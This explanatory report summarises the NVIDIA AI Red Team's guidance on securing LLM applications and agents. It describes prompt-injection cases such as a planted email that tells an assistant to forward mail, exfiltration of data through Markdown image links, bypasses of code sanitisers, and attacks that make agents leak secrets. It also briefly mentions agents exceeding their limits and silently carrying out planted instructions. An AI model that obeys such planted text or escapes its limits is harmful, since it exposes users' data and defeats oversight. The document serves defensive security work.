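# The NVIDIA AI Red Team's Guidance on Securing Applications Built on Language Models

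## What is the guidance, and what problem does it address?

NVIDIA, the company best known for its AI chips, has published advice since 2023 on building secure software around large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting programs behind chatbots and AI assistants. Most of it comes from the company's AI Red Team, which attacks NVIDIA's own AI systems before release so that developers can fix the weaknesses. The guidance is spread across blog posts and conference talks rather than set out in a single standard. It covers LLM-enabled applications, which send text to an LLM and use the reply, often together with other data and tools. The core advice is to treat whatever the model produces as if an attacker might have written it.

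A workplace assistant might answer questions from company documents and mail, and also send mail. When an employee asks what delivery dates a supplier promised, the application searches the document store and the mailbox, adds the passages it finds to the question, and sends everything to the model, which writes an answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and it means the company doesn't have to retrain the model whenever a document changes. If the employee then wants to send a reply, the model calls a tool, which is a function that lets it act on other systems. The 2023 guidance calls tools "plug-ins".

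Suppose one of the emails in that search came from a stranger and included a sentence telling the assistant to forward the employee's correspondence. The model receives the developer's instructions, the employee's question and the stranger's sentence as one stretch of text, and it may act on the stranger's sentence. Prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from what the developer intended. It is direct when the user types it, and indirect when it arrives in a document, email or web page, as in this example. Rich Harang, the NVIDIA security architect who wrote or presented much of the guidance, called the indirect kind one of the most challenging attacks in the TechTarget interview *Nvidia AI security architect discusses top threats to LLMs* (2024). In an indirect attack, the victim is an ordinary user, and a third party has gained influence over what that user sees.

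How much harm the stranger's sentence can do depends on the rest of the application. The stranger can spoil an answer even without the mail tool, and with it may also be able to have the company's mail sent to outsiders. Security engineers use the term trust boundary for the point where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one and the software must check it. NVIDIA's *Best Practices for Securing LLM-Enabled Applications*, from 15 November 2023, puts such a boundary between the model's responses and whatever processes them. The mail tool might, for example, block forwarding to anyone outside the user's address book. A related rule, least privilege, gives each user, program or tool only the access its task requires, so an assistant that only summarises mail should have no means of sending it. Both measures limit what the stranger's sentence can achieve, but neither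 prevents it from reaching the model.

### The team and its texts

In 2023 NVIDIA introduced the AI Red Team as a group of data scientists and offensive security professionals, who break into systems with permission. A slide from Harang's 2024 talk lists twelve people from the red team and the company's product security staff. Team members also develop garak, an open-source program that automatically tries known attacks on a model and had just under 120 attack probes, according to NVIDIA (2024). Harang is a Principal Security Architect who works on both designing defences and testing. According to NVIDIA's *Rich Harang* profile, he holds a doctorate in statistics and worked on machine learning and security at the US Army Research Laboratory, Sophos and Duo before joining the company. Becca Lynch is an offensive security researcher on the team, and NVIDIA's *Becca Lynch* profile credits her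 on two of the posts below.

Earlier in 2023, NVIDIA had disclosed several prompt-injection flaws in LangChain, an open-source library for building LLM applications, after reporting them privately to the library's developers. The November post was broader, explaining the main risks of such applications and how to design or evaluate a secure one. The next main source was *Practical LLM Security* (Harang, 2024), a talk given on 7 August 2024 at Black Hat USA, a large annual security conference. It described the attacks and weaknesses that the team had seen in deployed systems.

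A year later the subject had become agents, applications in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools. In *From Prompts to Pwns*, presented at Black Hat on 6 August, Lynch and Harang (2025) showed how attackers exploit agents and how developers can secure them. Their working definition was somewhat broader than usual and included any AI application that feeds a model's output into further requests or acts with authority the user has delegated to it.

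Three NVIDIA blog posts followed. *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team* (2 October 2025) describes the faults the team found most significant and how developers can fix them before release. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (30 January 2026) is narrower and stricter, with required and recommended controls for coding agents. These controls are built around the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program inside it can reach. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (30 July 2026) draws on six months of agent assessments to describe four recurring failures and rank the defences against them.

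The July post was still the newest entry in NVIDIA's *AI Red Team* index on 23 November 2026, but other parts of the company kept writing on the subject. On 21 August 2026, NVIDIA's AI safety and security teams published *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*. It starts from reports that summer by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, each of which described agents going beyond their intended limits, in some cases out of a laboratory environment and onto the open internet. The red team is mostly concerned with hostile outsiders, whereas the August post is concerned with the agent's own problem-solving. *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* still recommends much the same remedy, which is to place final authority in the environment around the agent, where the agent cannot decline to comply. Product announcements followed in September and October.

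### From three risks to three findings

The 2023 post divides the subject into three risks:

- Prompt injection: an attacker gains control of the model's output, and through it may influence the tools connected to the model.
- Information leaks: an attacker infers or extracts private data that developers used to train the model or that the application handles while running.
- Unreliability: the model is sometimes wrong simply by chance, which can mislead users and upset any software that relies on the answer.

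By October 2025 the team was reporting its three most significant findings instead:

- Applications ran code written by the model without enough isolation, which could give an attacker remote code execution, the ability to run commands of their choice on someone else's machine.
- RAG data stores had the wrong permissions, so that users could read documents closed to them, or outsiders could plant text for the model to retrieve.
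- Applications displayed active content from the model, meaning output that a browser acts on, such as an image it loads or a link it opens, and this could carry private data to an attacker's server.

The earlier list is organized by type of problem, and the 2025 list by where in an application a developer can look for problems. The 2025 list drops unreliability and has no separate entry for prompt injection, but prompt injection plays a part in all three of its findings. It can produce the malicious code, enter through the document store, or create the link that sends the data out.

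The list changed again in July 2026, when the systems tested were agents. It still includes running arbitrary code. The other three failures are agents that answered people who should not have had access to them, missing controls on network egress (the connections a program makes outward to other machines), and passwords or access keys that the agent could read in plain text. Agents hold more credentials than chatbots that only answer questions, and some of those tested held an individual user's credentials but would respond to any authorised user of the internal network.

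### What the team means by security

When the team introduced itself in 2023, its framework included "harm and abuse", which covered biased models, models put to malicious use, and models that misrepresent the setting in which people use them. Harang's 2024 talk defined security more narrowly. An early slide separates security properties from ethics, fairness and trustworthiness, which it describes as important but not "security" in the sense of the talk. Harang explains the narrower focus in the abstract, which appears in tl;dr sec's *Every AI Talk from BSidesLV and BlackHat USA 2024*. According to Harang, most research dealt either with social harms and content moderation or with the model in isolation. Fewer people were examining the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the whole application, where the team found most of the risk particular to LLM applications.

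Those three properties are older than AI. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data, integrity means that nobody can alter data or results without authority, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. Under this scheme, a reply from the workplace assistant that gives a stranger the employee's mailbox is a security failure, however polite it is, while an offensive reply is a problem for others to handle.

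Harang even left out jailbreaking, the practice of getting a model to disobey its instructions or safety rules, unless one were to "squint hard". Whether a jailbreak is a security problem depends on its consequences in a given application. Coaxing a chatbot into writing an offensive poem doesn't harm anyone else's data or machine. But similar persuasion can do harm when it is aimed at an agent that holds credentials, and in 2026 the team used it to make agents reveal secrets.

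The narrow scope is most limiting for wrong answers. In 2024 Harang's list of attacks seen in practice included two integrity failures, tampering with summaries and planting incorrect answers. A year later, Lynch and Harang advised developers to accept the risk of misinformation, use citations and educate users. The January 2026 guidance goes further and leaves inaccurate or manipulated output entirely to the user. That is defensible in a text about sandboxes, which can stop a program from opening a file but cannot detect a false summary. Still, a hospital worried about bad medical advice from its chatbot would need to find most of its guidance elsewhere.

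### The evidence, and NVIDIA's interest

The guidance rests on professional experience, which the team describes in approximate terms. Harang told the 2024 audience that he had helped test and secure "dozens" of LLM systems. The talk's abstract went further, stating that NVIDIA had built dozens of LLM applications and that the red team had helped secure all of them. The team again cited "dozens" in October 2025 and referred to "multiple" agents in July 2026. None of the posts gives a failure rate, explains how the team chose its systems, or reports measurements of an application before and after a fix.

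It is therefore unclear whether a "recurring" fault turned up in a tenth of the applications or in nearly all of them. The July 2026 post describes what the team typically saw when an agent proved exploitable, but gives no count of the agents that did not. The findings also depend on the mix of systems assessed. Harang warned in 2024 that RAG applications were over-represented because they were among the most common ones the team met, and most of the agents in the 2026 assessments were connected to chat. If the team worked on every application, as the 2024 abstract states, cherry-picking within NVIDIA is less of a concern, but the findings still come from one company with its own engineering habits.

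The reports do establish that these faults occur in real software, including software that professional developers meant to ship. Outsiders can check part of the record, because three of the flaws are listed in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Harang's slides cite two in LangChain, and the 2025 talk cites one in PandasAI, a data-analysis library that ran model-written code on its host machine.

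There is less evidence that the remedies work. NVIDIA's testers found agents significantly harder to test when they ignored unauthorised users, and found that strict egress controls made their attacks slower and less reliable. These observations are useful, but would be more so with timings or success rates. NVIDIA can publish data of this sort. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA research shows how agentic AI fails under attack* describes a separate project in which researchers from NVIDIA and the security firm Lakera AI released more than ten thousand traces of attack and defence runs, though their case study covered only one system, an NVIDIA research assistant.

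NVIDIA also has products in the areas the advice covers. The July 2026 post lists OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source environment for running agents in sandboxes, as an option alongside Docker and virtual machines. It also refers readers to a reference design in NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories*, whose second phase uses OpenShell. The software is free, but in September NVIDIA (2026) made it half of a safety platform that runs on the company's Vera processors and BlueField-4 networking hardware. A customer who follows the sandboxing advice is therefore a possible buyer. However, Harang was already recommending hardened, short-lived sandboxes in 2024 without naming an NVIDIA product, and the July post's first recommendation, to control who may use the agent, requires no particular vendor.

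The red team's advice on guardrails, the filters or second models that check a model's inputs and outputs, conflicts with NVIDIA's marketing. NVIDIA offers a product called NeMo Guardrails, and its *How Agentic AI Enables the Next Leap in Cybersecurity* lists Amdocs, Cerence AI and Palo Alto Networks among the users. NVIDIA's blog post *Three Ways to Ride the Flywheel of Cybersecurity AI* recommends guardrails as the best defense against prompt injection. Harang's slides describe them as supplementary, better suited to moderating conversations with well-meaning users than to stopping attackers.

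## Why does the guidance distrust model output, and why is a better prompt not enough?

The red team distrusts model output because of how a language model produces text. The model takes all the text so far and calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software around it picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. In his 2024 talk, Harang concluded from this that replies will sometimes be wrong by chance, and that anyone who can add text to the input can influence the reply.

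Because the model chooses each token partly at random, some errors happen by chance. If a particular mistake has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in any reply, an application that produces 10,000 replies has about a 63 percent chance of making it at least once. The model also can't take a token back, so the text that follows has to continue from the mistake. Models that write out their reasoning first can often catch and correct a mistake later, which makes this less serious than it was in 2024. In an example from NVIDIA's 2023 post, a model asked for a joke without the letter "e" wrote a joke containing two, then reported that there were none. Any software that relied on that count would have carried the error forward.

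The second conclusion matters more for security. The model receives a single sequence of tokens, with nothing built in to separate the developer's instructions from the material to work on. Harang illustrated this with a request to translate into German a passage that told the model to forget the translation and give the square root of 144. One reply translated the passage, another answered 12, and a third did both. Databases once had a similar problem, which programmers largely solved by sending the command and the user's data separately. Researchers have trained language models to treat instructions and data differently, but training only makes the right behaviour more likely.

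Harang therefore treats anyone who can get content into a prompt as an attacker, and advises developers to build whatever receives the reply as if it faced the open internet. This applies even if most replies are harmless, because an application can't reliably tell from a reply whether it is hostile. The same precautions also help against accidental errors. NVIDIA recommended them for both purposes in 2023, advising developers to limit what a tool accepts, check the values it receives, and "fail closed", which means stopping when data looks wrong.

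### The universal antipattern

At Black Hat in 2025, Lynch and Harang reduced the argument to what they called the "universal antipattern". An antipattern is a common design that tends to cause trouble, and this one has three parts:

1. Untrusted input enters the system.
2. Something that an attacker can manipulate, such as an LLM, interprets or alters the input.
3. The result goes to a tool, which acts on it.

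In the workplace assistant, these are the stranger's email, the model and the mail tool. Lynch and Harang warned that developers probably have more "tools" than they think. A browser that displays the model's reply acts on it, and so does a database that stores it.

In principle, a developer can break the pattern at any of the three points. But reading outside material is often the purpose of the product, and nobody can yet make a model immune to manipulation. Most of the advice therefore concerns the last point, where Lynch and Harang say most of the remaining risk lies.

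They also gave three first principles. Developers should assume prompt injection will succeed, much as network engineers plan for an intruder who is already inside. They should assume an attacker can use anything the model can see. They should also treat data as permanently untrusted once it has mixed with untrusted text. For example, if the assistant summarises the stranger's email and saves the summary, the planted instruction may survive in it and influence a conversation the following week.

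The last principle is burdensome because, taken literally, it means treating everything an agent writes after opening one unfamiliar web page as suspect. Lynch and Harang's answer was to track where untrusted data flows and ask for human approval when it approaches a sensitive action, so the user doesn't have to approve every step.

### Running code that a model wrote

Python, a programming language common in these applications, has functions called exec and eval that run text as code. They are convenient when a user wants a chart or calculation that the developer didn't foresee, because the model can write the code and the application can run it immediately. But that code has whatever access the application has, including its files and network connections, so anyone who can steer the model's reply can choose what the server does.

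In October 2025, NVIDIA's preferred fix was to avoid running generated code at all. Instead, the application reads the reply as a statement of what the user wants and matches it to a fixed set of functions that the developer has approved. In a sales dashboard, for example, the model might return a chart type, a column name and a range of dates. The application checks that the chart type is allowed and that the column exists, then calls its own charting function. An attacker who controls the reply can still produce a misleading chart, but can't open a private file, because no approved function does that. This limits users to what the developer planned for. If an application needs to run arbitrary code, NVIDIA recommends running it in a sandbox.

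An easier option is to sanitise the code by looking for dangerous operations and blocking them before running the rest. PandasAI, the data-analysis library in which the team found a flaw, restricted which modules the generated code could import and kept lists of what was allowed. According to NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems*, the red team got around these controls because generated code could reach forbidden functions through other libraries that the trusted ones had imported. The CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) traces the flaw to the library's implicit trust in any code its agent generated.

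Repairing the filter took several rounds. An outside researcher publicly reported a problem in April 2023, and NVIDIA reported more in June 2024. The maintainers released fixes in July and confirmed on 20 November that these stopped the original demonstration. Five days later NVIDIA sent them a new demonstration that worked despite the fixes. The CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and software makers disclose flaws, issued the public identifier CVE-2024-12366 in February 2025. By then the maintainers had added a component that uses a language model to check whether code is safe, and a sandbox that runs the code in a separate container. NVIDIA considers only the sandbox a reliable boundary and treats sanitising as an extra layer.

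One library doesn't prove that every sanitiser will fail. However, Python offers so many indirect routes to the same operation that a filter has to anticipate all of them, and the November demonstration suggests how hard that is even for maintainers who know what to look for. The check in the sales dashboard is on firmer ground because it only has to compare a short value with a short list. Isolation avoids the problem of prediction altogether by accepting that hostile code may run. Harang put it this way on a 2024 slide addressed to a successful attacker: "Enjoy your shell. With no external network. For the next 30 seconds." (A shell is a command line on the machine.)

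### Displaying what a model wrote

A reply can also do harm without running any code on the server. Many chat applications let the model format its replies in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images that the application turns into a web page. When the page includes an image, the user's browser automatically requests it from the address in the reply. That address can include extra text after the site's name, and the site's server can record it.

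An attacker who has planted an instruction in a document may therefore get the model to write an image address that contains part of the user's conversation. The browser sends it off as soon as the reply appears. A link can carry data in the same way, but only if the user clicks on it, and its visible text can hide where it leads. The security researcher Johann Rehberger published this problem in mid-2023, and the red team was still finding it more than two years later. In October 2025, NVIDIA recommended one or more of four remedies:

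- Allow images only from approved sites, using a content security policy, which is a set of rules that a website gives to the browser.
- Show the user the full address before opening a link, or make links inactive so that the user has to copy and paste the address.
- Try to remove Markdown, HTML, web addresses and other active content from the model's output.
- As a last resort, turn off active content in the interface altogether.

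These remedies differ in strength. The image restriction is enforced by the browser, so it works whatever the model writes, unless the attacker can collect data through an approved site. Showing the full address helps only users who read it. Removing active content works only if the filter recognises every form a link can take, and Harang's 2024 talk included an attack that got past a filter of this kind.

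Lynch and Harang went further in 2025 and advised developers to remove all links from model output and use only links from static sources. This is compatible with Harang's earlier advice to give users links to source documents, because the application knows which documents it retrieved and can add those links itself.

### Why prompts and guardrails do not restore trust

The most common mitigation the red team found in its 2026 assessments was a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) that warned against risky behaviour. The model receives the system prompt and the attacker's instruction in the same stream of text. A well-trained model will usually give the system prompt priority, but no separate mechanism makes the model obey it.

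NVIDIA's 2023 post required ordinary software outside the model to establish who the user is and what that user may see. Suppose a personnel assistant's prompt says that the current user is a junior employee, and the model decides which files to discuss. A skilled attacker could insert text that makes the model treat the user as someone else. If the application instead checks the user's login before it fetches any files, that text can't expose restricted files, because they never reach the model.

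NVIDIA also told developers to assume that a sufficiently motivated attacker can read everything in the prompt, including retrieved documents. The prompt therefore shouldn't contain passwords or any other information that the current user isn't allowed to see. Telling the model to keep something secret may even draw attention to it.

Filters on the model's answers can leak information too. Harang described a company that blocks any mention of a secret project. A user asks about "project c" and then "project cass", and each time the assistant replies that it can find no such project. When the user tries "project cassiterite", the assistant answers that it can't discuss that, which confirms the name. The leak is slow here because the user has to guess the whole word, but a stricter filter wouldn't remove it. Harang's solution was to deny the assistant access to documents about the project,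 so that it has nothing to refuse.

A guardrail can also be a second model acting as a judge. In its July 2026 post, NVIDIA reported that the red team had routinely subverted defences that relied on a model for enforcement, whether through a system prompt or a judge. The team instead puts deterministic controls first, which apply the same rule every time, such as a firewall that blocks a connection however persuasive the request.

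### Newer models are harder to manipulate

The best evidence that the red team's position is too pessimistic comes from recent tests of Anthropic's models. Models have improved considerably since 2024, and an attack that could work in theory matters less if it almost never works in practice. The Decoder reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, which showed no successful attacks on browser agents across 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attackers' success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent, down from 5.5 percent with the earlier Opus 4.8. These results came after OpenAI had conceded that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

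The team agrees that the newest models are harder to manipulate and recommends them as judges, but it puts this recommendation last in a list of eight controls, ordered roughly by importance, because someone with enough time and expertise can still manipulate nearly all of them. The Opus 5 figures don't settle the disagreement, because even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a result with no successful attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of just over 2 percent.

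Results for a single model can also vary greatly with the setting, so a developer who relies on results from one setting could badly misjudge the risk in another. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking enabled, a single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

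The number of attempts also matters in a larger study. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants had to make an agent take a harmful action and conceal it from the user. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants knew more about the target than most real attackers would, so these rates probably overstate what most attackers would achieve. But attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, which is more worrying than its per-attempt rate if an attacker can keep trying.

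A newer model is not always safer. In *INFUSE*, a test of 19 models as command-line agents (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), attacks succeeded 41.9 percent of the time against a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 17.6 percent against the older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-5 often carried out the planted instruction alongside the user's task. It completed the user's task in 94.3 percent of the attacked runs, so a user who looked only at the finished work might have noticed nothing wrong.

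### How much guardrails reduce attacks

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by NVIDIA and Lakera, measured attacks on a research assistant that searches documents and the web and writes a report. The researchers placed attacks either in the user's request or directly in the text that the search tools returned, so they didn't first have to get a malicious document into the search results. They devised 22 scenarios with 21 attacks each and ran every attack five times, for a total of 2,310 runs.

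For a few scenarios in which planted text made the assistant print unrelated links or phrases, Ghosh and colleagues added a rule against this to the prompt for the final step. The average risk score fell by about half, but at least one attack still succeeded completely in every scenario. They concluded that prompt-based defences were not enough on their own. They didn't measure whether the new rule made the reports less useful.

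A second experiment had a better result. Prompt rules combined with a small guard model cut the success rate of 2,200 requests for harmful material, disguised as research topics, from 24.0 to 3.7 percent. These were direct requests by users for unsafe content, which guard models are designed to detect. The experiment therefore supports using guardrails for content moderation, but offers little evidence that they would stop a planted instruction from making the model misuse a tool.

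Nguyen and colleagues tested that second use on tasks and attacks where agents were especially vulnerable. Without a defence, 58.2 percent of the attacks succeeded. Two guard models reduced this only to about 44 percent, while explicit instructions in the prompt to resist injection reduced it to 14.3 percent. The better prompt was worth having, but about one attack in seven still worked. The test also used a fixed set of 20 attacks, whereas a real attacker can revise one that fails. With the better prompt, the share of ordinary tasks completed rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but fell by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B.

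A stricter filter can also block more safe actions. *AgentTrust* (2026) compared several ways of deciding whether an agent's action is safe. A list of 50 handwritten patterns never blocked a safe action but missed 88.4 percent of the dangerous ones. NeMo Guardrails, which used a model with a custom prompt to judge each action, wrongly blocked 96.2 percent of the safe ones, including routine software installation. The comparison accompanied a competing tool and used NeMo Guardrails for something other than its main purpose, managing dialogue, so it is weak evidence of how well the product works in normal use. It does show that a developer can't assume a conversational guardrail will work when placed in front of an agent's tools.

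The red team suggests more limited uses for guardrails. In October 2025, NVIDIA suggested using them to check that retrieved documents were relevant to the user's question, which might catch some planted text before it reached the model. The application still has to limit what the model's reply can do in case the check misses something.

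## What should tools, data stores and agents be allowed to do?

Suppose an employee asks the workplace assistant to summarise the day's mail, and the model follows the instruction in the stranger's email to forward the employee's correspondence. The damage depends on what the mail tool lets the model do. Tools often have more functions, permissions or freedom than their task needs, which the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) calls "excessive agency".

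In its 2023 post, NVIDIA recommended strict limits on the actions available through each tool. A mail tool might require a message ID and an operation such as "reply" or "forward", and accept free text only for the body. The model then can't export the whole mailbox in one call or change the account's settings, because the tool has no operation for either. It can still forward messages one by one. Replying is also risky, because a reply to a hostile message goes to the attacker, and the model could paste other people's mail into it.

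Limiting recipients to the employee's address book stops the more obvious attack, because the model can't send anything to a stranger, whatever it writes. The limit does little against an attacker who is already a contact, such as someone who has broken into a supplier's account.

The tool also needs authority to open the mailbox. NVIDIA advised developers to keep the tool's account separate from the model's and to pass on the user's authority through a method such as OAuth2, a standard that lets people grant an application limited access without giving it their password. The tool then acts only for this employee, so the hostile message can't make it open a colleague's mail, as it might if the tool used one account with access to every mailbox in the company. The message could still make the tool forward the employee's own mail, since the employee is allowed to do that, unless the application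 requests only permission to read.

NVIDIA also wanted the application to tell the user what it was about to do and ask for approval before acting on a sensitive system, and to ask again when it used several tools in sequence. Here the assistant reads and then sends mail, so an employee who wanted only a summary sees a request to forward a contract to a stranger and, if attentive, will refuse.

If the model supplies a message ID that doesn't exist, or a recipient who fails the check, the application should stop and tell the user. Letting the model try again is dangerous because, according to NVIDIA, attackers most often build exploits from errors that compound over a chain of model and tool calls. Even with these checks, the hostile message can distort the summary, for example by making the model leave out a complaint.

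### Who can read the documents

In 2023, NVIDIA advised against training a model on sensitive documents and suggested RAG instead. A model trained on personnel files can't reliably restrict each file to the people entitled to see it, while a document store can check the user's rights before it returns anything. NVIDIA warned that tracking those rights would make the application more complex.

By 2024, this complexity was causing problems. In its write-up of Harang's talk that year, NVIDIA listed RAG security as the main subject. Harang observed that "people are terrible at setting and maintaining permissions", while RAG is very good at search. If someone mistakenly shares a salary spreadsheet with the whole company, it may go unnoticed for years until an employee asks an assistant about pay and the assistant retrieves it.

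In October 2025, NVIDIA listed three common ways in which document permissions fail:

- The permissions are wrong in the original system, such as Confluence or Google Workspace, and the RAG store copies the mistake.
- The store doesn't reproduce the original permissions, often because it collects documents with an access token that can read too much.
- The permissions change in the original system but the store is slow to catch up, so people who have lost access to a document can still get answers from it.

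Developers can fix the last two problems by checking the user's rights in the original system each time the user asks a question, although this may slow down the answer. They can't fix oversharing by a document's owner. Harang advised removing messy sources until someone has cleaned them up, and using the assistant to find the exposed documents. Training on sensitive data still isn't the better choice, because an administrator can correct a permission in minutes, while removing a document from a trained model is hard.

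### Who can write to the store

Anyone who knows the employee's address can send text to the mailbox, where the model can read it. Harang described a similar case in which an attacker silently shared a Google document with the victim, whose assistant then retrieved it. These attacks can be very precise. Lynch and Harang gave the example of an email that had no effect until the user asked about payroll, and then made the assistant ask for the user's password. Such a message is hard to detect because it stays inactive in every other conversation.

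Blocking mail from outsiders would solve the problem but make the assistant useless for summarising a day's mail. NVIDIA instead suggested keeping external mail as a separate source, or letting users choose among their own documents, their organisation's and everything available. For subjects such as personnel policy, a company can keep a small set of authoritative documents that few people can edit. With these measures, the hostile message could still spoil the mail summary but would no longer turn up in an answer about payroll.

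### Who can read the logs

Private text can also leak through logs, even when the assistant answers correctly. In an example from Harang's talk, a manager keeps notes on job candidates on a laptop and asks an application built on a cloud-hosted model to summarise them. The summary is fine, but the service logs the prompt and the reply, and the prompt contains long excerpts from the notes. Anyone with access to the logs can read those excerpts.

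Harang considered it best not to log prompts and replies at all or, if another company runs the model, to have a contract that forbids logging them. He ranked logging only for users who opt in second, and considered it bad to give the operations team all prompts and replies.

This advice is harder to follow with agents, because investigators need to know what an agent did. In August 2026, NVIDIA required session recording even for agents that work in isolation on disposable data, and full logging once they connect to approved services. Its reference design for agent workspaces mainly records events, such as network connections and tool use. These records usually reveal less than a log of every prompt, but the record of a call to the mail tool may still include the whole message, so the organization running the agent still has to decide who can read the records.

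### What changed with agents

The measures for the mail tool work because it has only a few operations. A coding agent often has a command line, which can do almost anything, and it runs with the developer's own permissions. Hostile text in a code repository can therefore lead to any action the developer could take. In January 2026, NVIDIA made three controls mandatory for such agents:

- **Limit network egress to known-good destinations.** This makes it much harder for an attacker to send data out or take remote control of the machine.
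- **Block writes outside the workspace,** the folder in which the agent is working. Some files elsewhere run automatically when the user opens a command line, so an attacker who can change them can run code outside the sandbox later.
- **Block writes to the agent's configuration files,** even inside the workspace. These files can contain commands that run on certain events or standing instructions for the agent, and a poisoned one in a shared repository can affect everyone who copies it.

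NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these limits. An application can inspect a command before running it, but if the command starts another program, the application can't monitor or control that program. An attacker can therefore run a forbidden program through a permitted one. The operating system's restrictions apply to every process in the sandbox, however it started.

The January post arranges permissions in four tiers:

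1. The organisation lists critical files outside the workspace that the agent can never touch, even if the user approves.
2. Inside the workspace the agent reads and writes freely, except for configuration files.
3. The organisation permits specific operations that a task needs, such as reading one particular access key.
4. The sandbox refuses everything else unless the user approves that particular action.

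Six months later, NVIDIA ranked its controls for agents in rough order of importance:

1. Let only specific, authenticated users interact with the agent.
2. Run commands only in a hardened sandbox that the agent can't reconfigure.
3. Refuse network egress by default and allow only the destinations the task requires.
4. Keep secrets, such as passwords and access keys, out of the agent's environment.
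5. Install software packages only from validated sources.
6. Provide only the tools the job requires.
7. Give the agent as little persistent storage as possible.
8. Use recent models, particularly as judges.

The January controls mainly defended against instructions hidden in documents, while the first item in July deals with people who talk to the agent directly. NVIDIA also recommended that an agent have no more permissions than the person using it.

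The fourth item is there because when network controls prevented the testers from sending credentials out directly, they could often persuade the agent to print them in the chat. Developers commonly keep passwords in environment variables, which are settings held in a program's memory, but an agent with a command line can display those too. NVIDIA recommended fetching secrets only when a process needs them, and using narrow, short-lived tokens that the application revokes when the task is done. The reference design goes further by putting a proxy between the agent and other systems. The proxy handles the real key, so the agent never sees it. An attacker might still use a hostile email to misuse the connection during the task, but couldn't get a key to use elsewhere.

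### Relying less on human approval

In 2023 NVIDIA relied on the user to confirm sensitive or chained actions. The January 2026 post warns that constant requests lead users to approve actions without reviewing them. It therefore reserves user approval for exceptions and forbids the software to reuse an earlier approval. If a user once lets the agent edit a startup file for a good reason, reusing that approval could later let an attacker add code to the file.

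There is now good evidence for the warning. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97 percent of permission requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic also paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers, in which each session included one request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have had less reason to be careful, but we would expect this decline if approval becomes a habit.

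Users can also make poor decisions because approval requests contain too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative, with some cases in both groups. For example, a command to run an installation script looks routine, but a user who approves it also approves whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests showing users whether they can undo an action and reserving stronger warnings for actions they can't undo.

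NVIDIA's ban on remembered approvals could worsen approval fatigue, since users have to answer the same request each time. The ban is workable only if the sandbox permits nearly all ordinary work and requests are rare. But remembering approvals has clear dangers. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without an approval request. Many of these rules covered any Python script, which in practice permits almost anything.

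Anthropic's solution is a classifier, a model that reviews each action in place of the user. In the same study, it blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, much better than the testers did. But Anthropic was promoting the classifier as a product, and the red team ranks model-based controls last. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often make users choose between repeated requests and an automated reviewer they have little control over. The January design reduces the need for both, because actions inside the sandbox's limits require no review and some actions outside them cannot be approved.

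NVIDIA's advice on human approval still varies. Its reference design requires approval for every action that changes a system, including updating a ticket, while the August 2026 post requires it only for high-impact work on production systems. The August rule fits the evidence better, because a person who approves dozens of ticket updates a day is more likely to miss a dangerous action.

### What the restrictions cost

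Strict limits also stop some legitimate work. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* for FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted, and treats anything derived from untrusted data as untrusted. Once the planning model, which chooses the agent's actions, reads an untrusted email, the system may block it from taking consequential actions.

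To avoid this, FIDES stores the email under a variable name and shows the planning model only the name. Suppose the employee asks the agent to summarize recent mail and send the summary to a manager. A separate model without tools writes the summary and stores it under another name, and the planning model sends it to the manager without reading it. The hostile instruction may spoil the summary, but it can't change the recipient or trigger a second email.

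Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o, the number of successful attacks fell from 152 for an ordinary agent to zero for FIDES with its rules enforced. Fewer tasks succeeded when there was no attack:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, tasks completed | FIDES with rules enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
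| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 47.6% |

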